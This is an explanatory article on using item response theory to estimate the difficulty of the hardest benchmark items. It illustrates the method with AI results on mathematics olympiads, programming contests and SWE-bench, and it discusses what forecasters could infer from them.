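A question provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of success, which is when ability equals difficulty. At a discrimination of 1, such a question provides 0.25 units of information. This drops to 0.10 if the question is two units too hard or too easy, and to 0.018 at four units. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred questions at exactly the model's level give a standard error of 0.2, but it would take about 1,400 questions four units away to reach the same standard error.

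Choosing items near a model's level can therefore greatly reduce the number of items a test needs. Hofmann and colleagues chose MMLU items this way and got more consistent results than with random selections fifty times as large. The same formula also implies that models that solve an item about half the time provide the best evidence of its difficulty, while models far below its level provide almost none.

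### Items that every model fails

Suppose the three models in the earlier example had all failed. The expected number of successes would then have to be 0, but the models' chances of success add up to more than 0 at every finite difficulty, so the difficulty estimate would increase without limit.

The likelihood shows the same thing. If a model of ability θ fails an item n times in independent attempts, the likelihood under the Rasch model is

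L(b) = (1 − σ(θ − b))ⁿ.

Raising the difficulty b always makes failure more probable, so the likelihood L(b) keeps rising towards 1. With 32 failures, L(b) is 5% if the item is 2.3 units above the model, 81% at 5 units, 99.9% at 10 units and slightly higher still at 20. Adding failures by other models does not give L(b) a maximum, because they also become more probable as b grows.

The failures do rule out low difficulties. If the model's true chance of success is p, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest chance of success that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

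p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 32 failures, p is 8.9%, which puts the item at least 2.3 units above the model. For 132 failures, p is 2.2%, which raises this lower bound to 3.8 units. Neither result sets an upper limit on the item's difficulty.

The bound rises by only one unit each time the number of failures grows by a factor of about 2.7. In the long-tailed benchmark from the previous section, the hardest item is ten units above the model that scores 90%. Under the Rasch model, establishing a gap that large would take about 66,000 failures. Failures by weaker models provide even less evidence. If an item is far beyond all the models, a failure by a model two units below the best one provides about a seventh as much evidence as a failure by the best.

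These bounds also assume a discrimination of 1. At a discrimination of 0.5, the same 32 failures put the item at least 4.6 units above the model, and at a discrimination of 2, they put it at least 1.2 units above. If every model fails an item, there is no way to tell from the results which discrimination is correct.

Software will often report a finite difficulty even for an item that a model has failed on every attempt. That number comes from the prior, which is the researcher's assumption about the item's difficulty before seeing any results. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on the model's ability. With standard deviations of 1, 3 and 10, the same 32 failures give a most probable difficulty of 2.5, 4.2 and 6.2 units above the model's ability, respectively.

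A single success is enough to put an upper limit on the confidence interval for an item's difficulty. If the model solves the item once in 32 attempts, the best estimate of the item's difficulty is 3.4 units above the model's ability, with a wide 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 7.1.

Many researchers avoid the problem by removing these items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped every item on which all models had the same result. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) removed 1,685 items, or 8% of their collection, because all the generative models gave the same answer, which in most cases was correct. They also capped difficulty at two standard deviations above the average model's ability. Both choices are sensible for comparing existing models or for finding wrong answer keys, which was Land and Bikel's aim. But they make the data less useful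 to forecasters, because they remove or compress the part of the benchmark left for future models to solve.

Hernández-Orallo (2026) states in *Artificiality's First Exam* that IRT cannot predict the difficulty of an item that nobody has solved. Expert ratings and human times can still give some indication of its difficulty, but they match models' results imperfectly and are least reliable for the hardest items.

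### When is a tail heavy?

Even for items that some models solve, an IRT scale has no fixed zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted chances of a correct answer stay the same. In the two-parameter model, doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. Land and Bikel, for example, set the average ability of their models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The size of a unit then depends on how much the chosen models vary in ability, so a difficulty of 2 in their work is not comparable with a difficulty of 2 in someone else's.

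It is also possible to stretch the scale unevenly. If A = e^θ and B = e^b, the Rasch model becomes

P = A / (A + B).

This version makes the same predictions as the original, so no set of results could support one over the other. But the items are spaced very differently, as they were on the doubling scale in the previous section. A set of items whose difficulties form a bell curve on the original scale has a heavy tail of very hard items on the new one.

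Whether a benchmark is heavy-tailed therefore depends on the chosen scale as well as the items. The description has a definite meaning only when difficulty is measured in a unit from outside the statistical model, such as human working time or computing power. For example, someone could check whether a tenth of the items would take an expert more than a hundred times as long as the typical item.

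Difficulty can be expressed in human time, because tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for models. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found that each additional unit of difficulty on its item response theory (IRT) scale corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, so an item ten units harder would take a person roughly 3,500 times as long. That ratio is an average over tasks that people have already timed, and nobody knows whether it holds for much harder ones.

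Hernández-Orallo proposes measuring difficulty in a unit based on computing power. The test items are sequences that a model has to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". An item's difficulty is the number of bits needed to describe its rule, given the visible part of the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply it. A language model's probabilities determine the number of bits, so a rule that follows naturally from the sequence needs few bits. Each extra bit doubles the effort of an ideal search for the answer.

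The test's maker starts from the rule, so they can estimate an item's difficulty before any model has solved it. Across twelve language models, success fell as the number of bits rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The estimate is an upper bound, since a model may find a shorter route to the answer. The method also works only for items built from a known rule, which excludes most existing benchmarks and any problem that people have not yet solved.

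Measuring difficulty in search steps rather than bits is like measuring it in hours rather than the logarithm of hours. A distribution can have a heavy tail in one unit but not in the other, so a forecaster needs to say which unit they are using.

### More than one kind of ability

The Rasch and two-parameter models both place all AI models and questions on a single scale. If that is right, a better AI model is better at everything, apart from chance and differences in discrimination. The medical exam is a clear counterexample if people are included. Many questions that students find hard are easy for nearly every language model, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups.

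Language models also differ among themselves. Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities and gives each item a weight for each of them:

P = σ(a(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + … − b)).

Here θ₁ might be mathematical ability and θ₂ programming ability, and k₁ and k₂ measure how much the item depends on each. Researchers usually identify the abilities from the data and name them afterwards.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single ability explained only 47% of the variation in models' results across the eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, and both correlated negatively with one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more requests of all kinds scores higher on the first two and lower on the third, so an average of the three would hide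 the trade-off. These results are stronger evidence about safety tests than about tests of mathematics or programming, where there is no similar reason for a gain on one test to cause a loss on another.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) compared the one-dimensional and multidimensional approaches for tests of capability in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, using 65 language models and 163 tasks. Their multidimensional version has one general ability that affects every item and several narrower abilities. After seeing a new model's results on just 16 items, it predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points, and it outperformed the one-dimensional version. The general ability was still useful, though. One dimension may also be enough within a single benchmark, since Hofmann and colleagues tried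 several dimensions on each of six benchmarks and got worse results than with one.

The distance to an unsolved item is harder to define when ability has several dimensions. Suppose an item gives mathematics a weight of 0.2 and programming a weight of 0.8, and the best model's weighted ability is one unit below the item's difficulty. The model could close the gap by gaining 1.25 units in programming or 5 units in mathematics, so the item is closer to being solved if developers are improving programming than if they are improving mathematics. When every model fails the item, the results do not reveal its weights either, and a forecaster has to judge from its content which skills it requires.

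## What did mathematics olympiads show about the hardest problems?

Mathematics olympiads are a useful test case for forecasters because an expert has rated the difficulty of many individual problems, and AI models advanced through nearly the whole range of ratings in about two years. By August 2025, the best models had solved problems at every level except the top one. Forecasters then had to judge whether the remaining problems were slightly or far too hard for the models.

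### Three contests on one scale

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 problems. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are much harder. Both have six problems, three on each of two days, with 4.5 hours per day. Contestants write proofs, and expert graders score each from 0 to 7 points, for a maximum total of 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point.

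AIME problems get harder from the first to the fifteenth. Each day of an olympiad usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem in that order, so Problems 3 and 6 are normally the hardest. The order is only a rough guide, since the organisers sometimes misjudge how hard a problem is.

In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Evan Chen (2025), who coaches the US team, rates each olympiad problem separately by its difficulty for well-trained students. A 5 is very easy by IMO standards and a 25 is medium. No country's whole team should get full marks on a 40, and usually only a handful of students solve a 45. A 50 is "brutal", with fewer than about five solvers. Problems unsuitable for a timed exam are rated above 50.

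The ratings are Chen's opinion, and Chen sometimes deliberately departs from contest results. Problems 2 and 3 of the 2017 IMO are both rated 40, although contestants averaged 2.3 points on Problem 2 and 0.04 on Problem 3. Chen thinks Problem 2 left students too little time for Problem 3, and has seen many students solve Problem 3 when they had it on its own.

Epoch AI combined MOHS with ratings from Art of Problem Solving to put all three contests on one scale. The table gives the combined scale and the best results on the 2025 contests. Most of the results come from MathArena, which runs models on new competitions before the problems can enter the models' training data.

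| Rating | Problems | Number in 2025 | Best results by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | AIME 1–13 | 26 | Several models above 95% at each rating |
| 6 | AIME 14–15 | 4 | GPT-5 at 69% |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 5–15 | 5 | Models had solved every problem at least once |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 20–35 | 4 | Models had solved every problem at least once |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 40–50 | 2 | No solutions |

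On problems rated 6 or 7 for difficulty, the models' main weakness was unreliability. GPT-5 solved each of the four problems at least once, but succeeded in only 11 of 16 attempts (69%). Epoch AI also checked 15 problems of similar difficulty from HMMT, a student-run competition. GPT-5 scored 78% on these and solved 14 of them at least once. Other models solved the remaining one.

The evidence at rating 8 was thinner. It came from unreleased models at the IMO and from xAI's own report that Grok 4 Heavy had solved two USAMO problems. Epoch's count of four problems is also slightly uncertain, because Chen's June 2025 chart would put a fifth at this rating.

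An average score would have hidden most of this. A model that solved every problem up to rating 5 and 69% of those at rating 6 would score about 96% on the AIME, which has no problems above rating 6. The format also changes between ratings 6 and 7, from giving an answer to writing a proof. Epoch AI noted that developers had trained language models largely on problems with short answers, which helps explain why models that did well on the AIME could fail even the easier olympiad problems.

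### Three problems at the top

The zero at rating 9 is based on only two problems, one from each olympiad. The best attempt on the USAMO problem, by o3-mini, earned half a point out of 7. The unreleased models that did best at the IMO had no published results on that problem, so their published results covered only one problem at this rating.

Epoch AI therefore tested the public version of Google's Deep Think on two problems from the 2024 IMO with easily checked answers. One had a combined rating of 8 and the other a 9. Deep Think failed all ten attempts at each. By the formula for repeated failures in the previous section, ten failures on a problem are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. The public version was also weaker than the one Google had used at the IMO, scoring 61% on the 2025 problems compared with 83%. Epoch acknowledged that three problems were a very small sample and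 that its conclusion assumed they were not highly unusual.

A more specialised AI system had already solved the harder of the two 2024 problems. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, had solved Problem 6 of that year's IMO, a problem only five contestants solved. People first had to translate the problems into the formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. The proof was also unlike a human one, and Epoch AI describes it as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. Still, when Epoch drew its chart, "no solution at rating 9" was true of language models on the 2025 problems but not of AI in general.

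AlphaProof's results also cast doubt on how well the ratings apply to machines. AlphaProof solved that algebra problem, which has a MOHS rating of 40, but failed a combinatorics problem rated 35. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave the combinatorics problem to another model, o4-mini, 100 times, and it failed every time. Combinatorics problems often have unfamiliar set-ups and depend less on background knowledge, so they may require an ability that a single difficulty rating does not capture.

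### What the 2025 gold medal revealed

In a forecast published before the 2025 IMO, Burnham gave a 60% chance that at least one general-purpose language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that one would find a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6. Burnham also warned that a medal is a poor measure of ability, because the score it requires depends on how well the human contestants do.

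Experimental models from Google and OpenAI then each solved Problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Burnham had put the probability of a model solving Problem 3 at no more than 5%, but the problem turned out to be far easier than its position suggested. Evan Chen (2025), who helped grade it, recalls in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that he had a full solution within about an hour, when 4.5 hours is often not enough for a problem in that position.

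Even so, the 5% forecast was probably too low. It was about Problems 3 and 6, whose difficulty varies from year to year. According to Chen's chart, at least one of them had a rating of 30 or lower in six of the 25 IMOs from 2000 to 2024, and Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem with a rating of 30. If it had an even chance of solving such a problem, its chance of solving Problem 3 or Problem 6 was about 12%.

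The next table compares the ratings in 2024, when Google's systems earned a silver medal, with those in 2025.

| Problem | MOHS, 2024 | Google's systems, 2024 | MOHS, 2025 | Google and OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Solved | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | 25 | Solved | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | 45 | Failed | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | 10 | Solved | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | 35 | Failed | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | 40 | Solved | 50 | Failed |

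The AI systems that earned gold-medal scores in 2025 solved more problems than AlphaProof, which earned a silver-medal score in 2024, but none as hard as the hardest one AlphaProof had solved. In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham attributed the lack of new information to bad luck in the choice of problems. Five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the other, Problem 6, was much harder than anything AI had solved. The results therefore showed only that the models' ability was somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", and the failure on Problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

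Chen's ratings support this. Every IMO from 2000 to 2024 except 2001 had at least one problem rated between 30 and 45, the range that would have been informative. The 2025 IMO had none. It barely separated the best students either. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, notes that 45 of the 72 human gold medallists also scored exactly 35 points.

In Problem 6, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid to leave exactly one uncovered square in each row and column. A simple arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, but the answer is 2,112. Willison reports that only 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks. The models failed even to find the right number, which is easier than proving that no smaller number works.

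Burnham's argument has a good answer, part of which Burnham gave in the same article. The models had one submission per problem, and all five of their proofs were complete. A model that succeeds 70% of the time on each problem has a 17% chance of solving five out of five, and it needs an 87% success rate for an even chance. Unlike AlphaProof a year earlier, the 2025 models wrote ordinary prose, which no program could check with certainty, and worked within the contestants' time limit. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the IMO's president as saying that the graders found Google's proofs clear and precise.

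Public models were much less reliable at the time. None solved Problem 1 in MathArena's tests, although it was the easiest for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve Problem 3. MathArena had also helped the models by letting them write 32 drafts and choose among them.

The two views are compatible, because solving five easy or medium problems was good evidence that models had become reliable at that level but very weak evidence about the hardest problem they could solve.

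### What happened in 2026

The USAMO, held in March, was the first of the two olympiads in 2026. According to Enterprise DNA, MathArena gave GPT-5.4 a score of 95.24%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. A year earlier, the best models had scored close to zero when they first took the 2025 paper. Two MathArena members wrote a detailed rubric for each problem, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes, and a jury of three language models graded the solutions.

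GPT-5.4's score is equivalent to 40 of the 42 points. Even if it lost both points on the hardest problem, it averaged 5 out of 7 there, so it must have solved or nearly solved that problem in most attempts. Chen's June 2025 chart predates the contest and doesn't rate its problems. But nine of the ten USAMOs from 2016 to 2025 had at least one problem with a MOHS rating of 40 or more, so GPT-5.4 probably solved a problem at rating 9.

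*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters and a large amount of computing power, also did well, earning 35 points on the same exam. It failed only Problem 2 and got full marks on Problems 3 and 6, so the order of the problems was again a poor guide to which ones would be hard for a model.

Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the IMO in July, Huawei with its system Celia and Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote) with dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for official grading.

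The paper was hard for weaker systems. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, published the official marks of a system from the chip company NVIDIA. It earned 30 points, one more than the cutoff for gold:

| Problem, IMO 2026 | Subject | NVIDIA's official marks (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replacing numbers on a blackboard | 7 |
| 2 | Geometry of a triangle | 7 |
| 3 | Game of dividing a stick | 1 |
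| 4 | Game of cutting a triangle | 7 |
| 5 | Inequality for an unknown function | 7 |
| 6 | Proving that a sequence repeats its pattern | 1 |

The system started with 384 proof attempts per problem. It scored each one with a panel of model judges and rewrote the best, for up to eight rounds. It had its four complete proofs within 76 minutes, and searching until the deadline gained nothing more. Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue after the contest. More than eight hours in, the system produced a better proof for Problem 6, to which independent mathematicians unofficially gave 4 points, but its result on Problem 3 did not improve.

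Problem 3 also separated weak models from strong ones in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which describes runs of five models on the six problems. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs with software for AI agents, but Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. By October, the agent system in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) had also solved all six with GPT-5.6 and with Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The system wrote its proofs in a formal language, as AlphaProof had.

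These formal proofs and the official marks matter because model judges can be too generous on the hardest problems. NVIDIA's judges and a separate jury of models gave its system about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. Correcting an error of that size would lower GPT-5.4's USAMO score from 40 to 38, and the model would still average at least 3 out of 7 on its worst problem.

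None of the 2026 results has a MOHS rating. But each of the ten IMOs from 2016 to 2025 had at least one problem rated 40 or more, and the low cutoff for gold suggests that the 2026 paper was no easier than usual. The perfect scores therefore almost certainly include at least one problem at rating 9.

### How long the barrier lasted

The apparent barrier at rating 9 lasted at most 11 months from August 2025, and probably about seven if the hardest USAMO problem belonged at that rating. Problem 6 from the 2025 IMO, which had done most to create the apparent barrier, remained unsolved for longer. It is one of the 100 olympiad combinatorics problems in *ComBench* (2026), published in June. None of the models tested there solved it, including GPT-5.5, which had the highest overall score at 65.4%.

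Models had thus probably started to solve top-rated problems months before they could solve this one. Part of the reason is that rating 9 covers everything from 40 to 50, which includes both problems that well-prepared teams may solve and problems that almost no one can. The subject, combinatorics, may also have mattered, since AlphaProof had failed there too.

The average score hid this difference. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that solved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO by March 2026. The 30-billion-parameter model that did well on the USAMO solved the same five. Small models had matched the previous summer's best AI score, which was progress in efficiency, but they still had not solved Problem 6.

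A forecaster in August 2025 could have known that language models had solved a problem rated 30 on the MOHS scale, that AlphaProof had solved one rated 40, and that none of these systems could yet solve one rated 50. Language models were also improving quickly. They did badly on the whole USAMO in March, Deep Think solved the problem rated 30 in May, and two models solved five IMO problems in July with one submission each. Equal steps on the MOHS scale don't represent equal increases in ability, so predicting an exact date from this trend would have been unwise, but there was no good reason to think that models were years away from solving problems rated 40 to 45.

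A reasonable forecast would have given perhaps a three-in-four chance that a language model would solve a new problem rated 40 or 45 within a year. Those odds are easier to choose with hindsight, and a forecast of one in two would also have been defensible. Problems rated 50 needed a separate and much less certain forecast, because the 2025 papers included only one, and the models' failure to solve it gave almost no evidence of how close they were to succeeding.

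## What did programming contests show about the hardest problems?

Unlike mathematics olympiads, programming contests give forecasters difficulty ratings based on contestants' results rather than one expert's opinion. In mid-2025, none of the 20 AI models tested on a large collection of contest problems solved any of the highest-rated ones. About a year later, AI systems outscored every human at two of the most prestigious contests.

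### One scale for problems and contestants

In a programming contest, people have a few hours to write programs that solve a set of problems, and a judging system runs each submission against hidden tests. Codeforces, the best-known website for these contests, rates contestants with a version of the Elo system from chess. Novices are rated around 800 and the best contestants around 3800. According to Codeforces, someone with a 200-point lead over another contestant has about a 75% chance of placing higher, and a 400-point lead raises that to about 90%.

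Codeforces also rates the problems after each contest. A problem has a rating of 2400 if a contestant rated 2400 has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. For a contestant with rating r and a problem with rating d, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, calculate the chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

A contestant rated 2000 has a 1/11, or 9%, chance of solving a problem rated 2400, because the exponent is 400/400 = 1. The chance is 91% on a problem rated 1600 and 0.3% on one rated 3000. This is the Rasch model in different units, with one Rasch unit equal to about 174 rating points.

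Forišek (2009), in *Using Item Response Theory to Rate (not only) Programmers*, had already proposed rating contestants with IRT, partly because it also allows comparison of the difficulty of past tasks. However, the formula only approximates what Codeforces does. According to *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021), the site built its own system, which includes ad hoc adjustments and has no published statistical justification.

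Unlike the percentage of problems solved, a model's rating accounts for how hard the problems were. Zheng and colleagues found that the model o4-mini-high solved 75% of problems that use "two pointers", a way of scanning a list from two positions, but only 37% of problems that use "segment trees", a structure for answering questions about parts of a list. The segment tree problems were much harder, with an average rating of 2629, compared with 1777 for the two pointers problems. After adjusting for difficulty, the model's rating was higher on segment trees (2495) than on two pointers (1923).

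### LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025

LiveCodeBench Pro had 584 problems in April 2025, mostly from Codeforces and the contests that lead to the two main international finals. Zheng and colleagues collected the problems as contests took place, before solutions could appear online. Medallists from programming olympiads labelled each problem with the techniques it requires, and at least one other expert checked the labels. The medallists also recorded whether the main challenge was knowledge of standard methods, step-by-step logic, or noticing something that makes the problem simple.

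The difficulty tiers came from the Codeforces scale. These were the results of the three best models with one attempt per problem:

| Tier | Problem rating | o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Up to 2000 | 83.1% | 70.4% | 77.5% |
| Medium | 2001–3000 | 53.5% | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Hard | Above 3000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zheng and colleagues took the models' scores of zero on hard problems as evidence of a large gap between models and the best people. The gap was real, but the zeros added little to what the ratings already implied. With an overall rating of 2116, o4-mini-high had at most a 0.6% chance of solving any one hard problem. Even on a hundred such problems, its most likely score was zero.

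However, the formula fits the models rather badly. If the medium problems were spread evenly between 2000 and 3000, the formula would have a contestant rated 2116 solving about 19% of them, but o4-mini-high solved 53.5%. Unless nearly all of those problems were close to 2000, its success rate fell more slowly with difficulty than a person's would. It might therefore have been expected to solve a few problems on the hard tier, so the zeros there were somewhat more informative than the rating suggests.

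The models did worst on problems that depend on noticing a key fact. Most had ratings below 1500 on game theory, greedy algorithms and problems that fit no standard category. In one two-player colouring game, the key fact is that a table of small cases repeats every 34 steps, and a program that uses it takes about twenty lines. Models also struggled with problems that require handling many separate cases, and with interactive problems, where the solution must exchange messages with the judging program.

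To see why models failed, the medallists compared 125 rejected submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. O3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithm than the people did, but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. It also failed the examples printed in the problem statement 45 more times, which is less surprising because it couldn't run its code before submitting.

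These results are now out of date. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard lists ratings of 2176 for GPT-5, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The formula gives a model rated 2887 a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, compared with 0.6% for o4-mini-high. Open models have improved too. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, measured 83.8% for GLM 5.2 with one attempt per problem, but that figure averages across the tiers.

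The original LiveCodeBench, which has easier problems, is saturated. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) page lists a top score of 90.52%, and the company no longer runs new models on the benchmark. *BenchEvolver* (2026) used language models to make harder versions of some of the benchmark's solved problems. These and 27 difficult originals formed a set of 91 problems, on which scores ranged from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 62.6% for GPT-5.5. Making the problems harder allowed a benchmark that had almost stopped separating models to do so again.

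### The 2025 finals

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the main contest for university students. In its World Finals, teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a problem counts only if a program passes every test. The 2025 finals had 12 problems and 139 teams. The scoreboard from ICPC (2025) shows how unevenly difficult the problems were:

| Problem | Teams that solved it |
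|---|---|
| D, L | 138 each |
| F, I | 135 each |
| J | 128 |
| K | 72 |
| H | 66 |
| A | 45 |
| E | 20 |
| B | 8 |
| G | 2 |
| C | 0 |

Nearly every team solved the same five problems, so a score of 5 out of 12, or 42%, was close to the minimum. Near the top, fourteen teams solved nine each. In *Comments on World Finals Baku's Problemset*, chenjb (2025) complained that the fourth-place team won gold while the 17th-place team won nothing, though both had solved the same number of problems. Their ranks differed only because of their speed and number of wrong submissions.

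OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad says in a statement quoted by Willison that the system solved 11 problems on its first submission for each and the hardest on its ninth.

Difficulty for human teams was a poor guide to which problems Google's system would fail. The system solved 10 problems, including Problem C, which no human team solved. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes Problem C, in which a network of ducts must be opened and closed so that liquid fills a set of reservoirs as fast as possible. The system solved it within half an hour by giving each reservoir a priority and searching for the priorities that constrain the flow most. It failed on two other problems, each of which at least two human teams had solved.

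Both companies kept to the five-hour limit, but the AI systems worked differently from a human team sharing one computer. Google ran several AI agents that each proposed solutions, tested them and built on one another's attempts. OpenAI had GPT-5 and an experimental model write solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access. ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not check the system or how Google had run it.

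The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the equivalent contest for school students, who compete individually. It has six problems, each worth 100 points, over two days. Contestants can earn partial credit by solving restricted versions of a problem, called subtasks, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI's system ranked sixth in 2025 when compared with 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). A year earlier, OpenAI's system was in the 49th percentile and just missed a bronze medal.

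Percentiles are another uneven scale. Many contestants near the middle have similar abilities, so a moderate improvement there can move a system past a large share of them. A jump from the middle of the field to the top 2% can therefore look larger than it is.

### The 2026 contests

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites the world's best competitive programmers to its World Tour Finals. In 2026 the algorithm contest had five problems, two of them unusually hard even for AtCoder. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes an exhibition match in which OpenAI's system solved all five. No person solved problem C or problem E, and the human runner-up scored 4,300 points to the system's 8,300.

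The system solved Problems A, B and C quickly, though no finalist solved C. It needed about three hours for D, which at least one person solved, and longer for E. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system had usually finished earlier contests in under an hour and could not have solved most of these problems six months before the match.

At the IOI in August, a system from NVIDIA scored 535.4 points out of 600. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and the gold threshold was 361.12. Ficek and colleagues ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

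People and the AI system were both limited to 50 submissions per problem, but the system used up to 760 GPUs and chose its submissions from up to 1,800 candidate programs per problem. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote about 200 candidates, submitted ten that behaved differently from one another and used the resulting subtask scores to guide the next round. In the fifth round, it wrote 1,000 candidates, tested them on inputs it had created and submitted the ten that did best.

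This procedure has a large effect on the score. On the 2025 IOI problems, an earlier version of the same model scored 304 points with one attempt per problem and 502 with five rounds of attempts and feedback. For the live contest, Ficek and colleagues chose a compressed version of their model because it generated text 3.7 times as fast and could therefore try more programs, even though it did worse on a single attempt (52.8% instead of 59.4%).

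The system's margin over the best human was also smaller than it looks. In five later runs with the standard procedure, the system averaged 521.72 points, and its lowest score was 495.0, slightly below the human winner's. The total of 535.4 does not show what remained unsolved, because the missing 64.6 points could be most of one problem or a difficult subtask in each of several.

By November, even the total score was no longer useful for comparing the leading models, because Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both had 100% on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) leaderboard.

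### A contrast from practical software work

Contest organisers deliberately include problems that hardly anyone will solve. Benchmarks made from ordinary software work often have very few hard items. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, in which a model has to fix a reported problem in existing code and pass the project's tests. OpenAI, which released this selection in 2024, had software developers estimate how long each fix would take an engineer who already knew the code:

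| Estimated time | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | About 195 | 39% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | About 260 | 52% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8.4% |
| More than 4 hours | 3 | 0.6% |

Only 45 of the 500 tasks, or 9%, would take more than an hour. A model that scores 80% has solved 400 tasks, which could include all 45 of these or none of them. The score is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0% to 100% on work that takes longer than an hour, and it is even less informative about work that takes a day.

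Only a score above 91% proves that a model solved any of the longer tasks. Digital Applied (2026) lists June 2026 scores of 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 must therefore have solved at least 20 of the 45 longer tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could have reached its score without solving any. Both models probably solved more than these minimums, because models also fail some short tasks, including some with faulty tests.

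Designers can recover some of the lost information by reporting the hardest items separately. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has 642 tasks, of which the leading systems solve about 99%. It includes a hard group of 51 tasks, selected with expert checks from those that models had failed. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini scored equally on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini 30, a difference of only 2.5 percentage points in the overall score. The hard group still does not separate the top four systems, and separating them would require harder tasks than the benchmark contains.

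### Is a rating a better unit than a percentage?

For a forecaster in mid-2025, a rating was more useful than the score on the hard tier, because every model scored zero there and so there was no trend to extend. The rating of o4-mini-high was 339 points above that of o3-mini, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, and 884 points below the level needed for an even chance of solving a problem rated 3000. A rating also doesn't have to level off once a model has solved most of the existing problems, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones.

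Extrapolating the rating would still have given a very rough date, because the gains were uneven. GPT-5 led o4-mini-high by only 60 points. Gemini 3 Pro then added 263, and Gemini 3.1 Pro another 448. Some of this unevenness may come from changes in the problems, since LiveCodeBench Pro keeps adding new ones and evaluators may have tested later models on different sets.

Test conditions matter at least as much. Zheng and colleagues rated o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting at 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and the ability to run code. The 926-point difference between the lowest and highest of these ratings is larger than the gap between o4-mini-high and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

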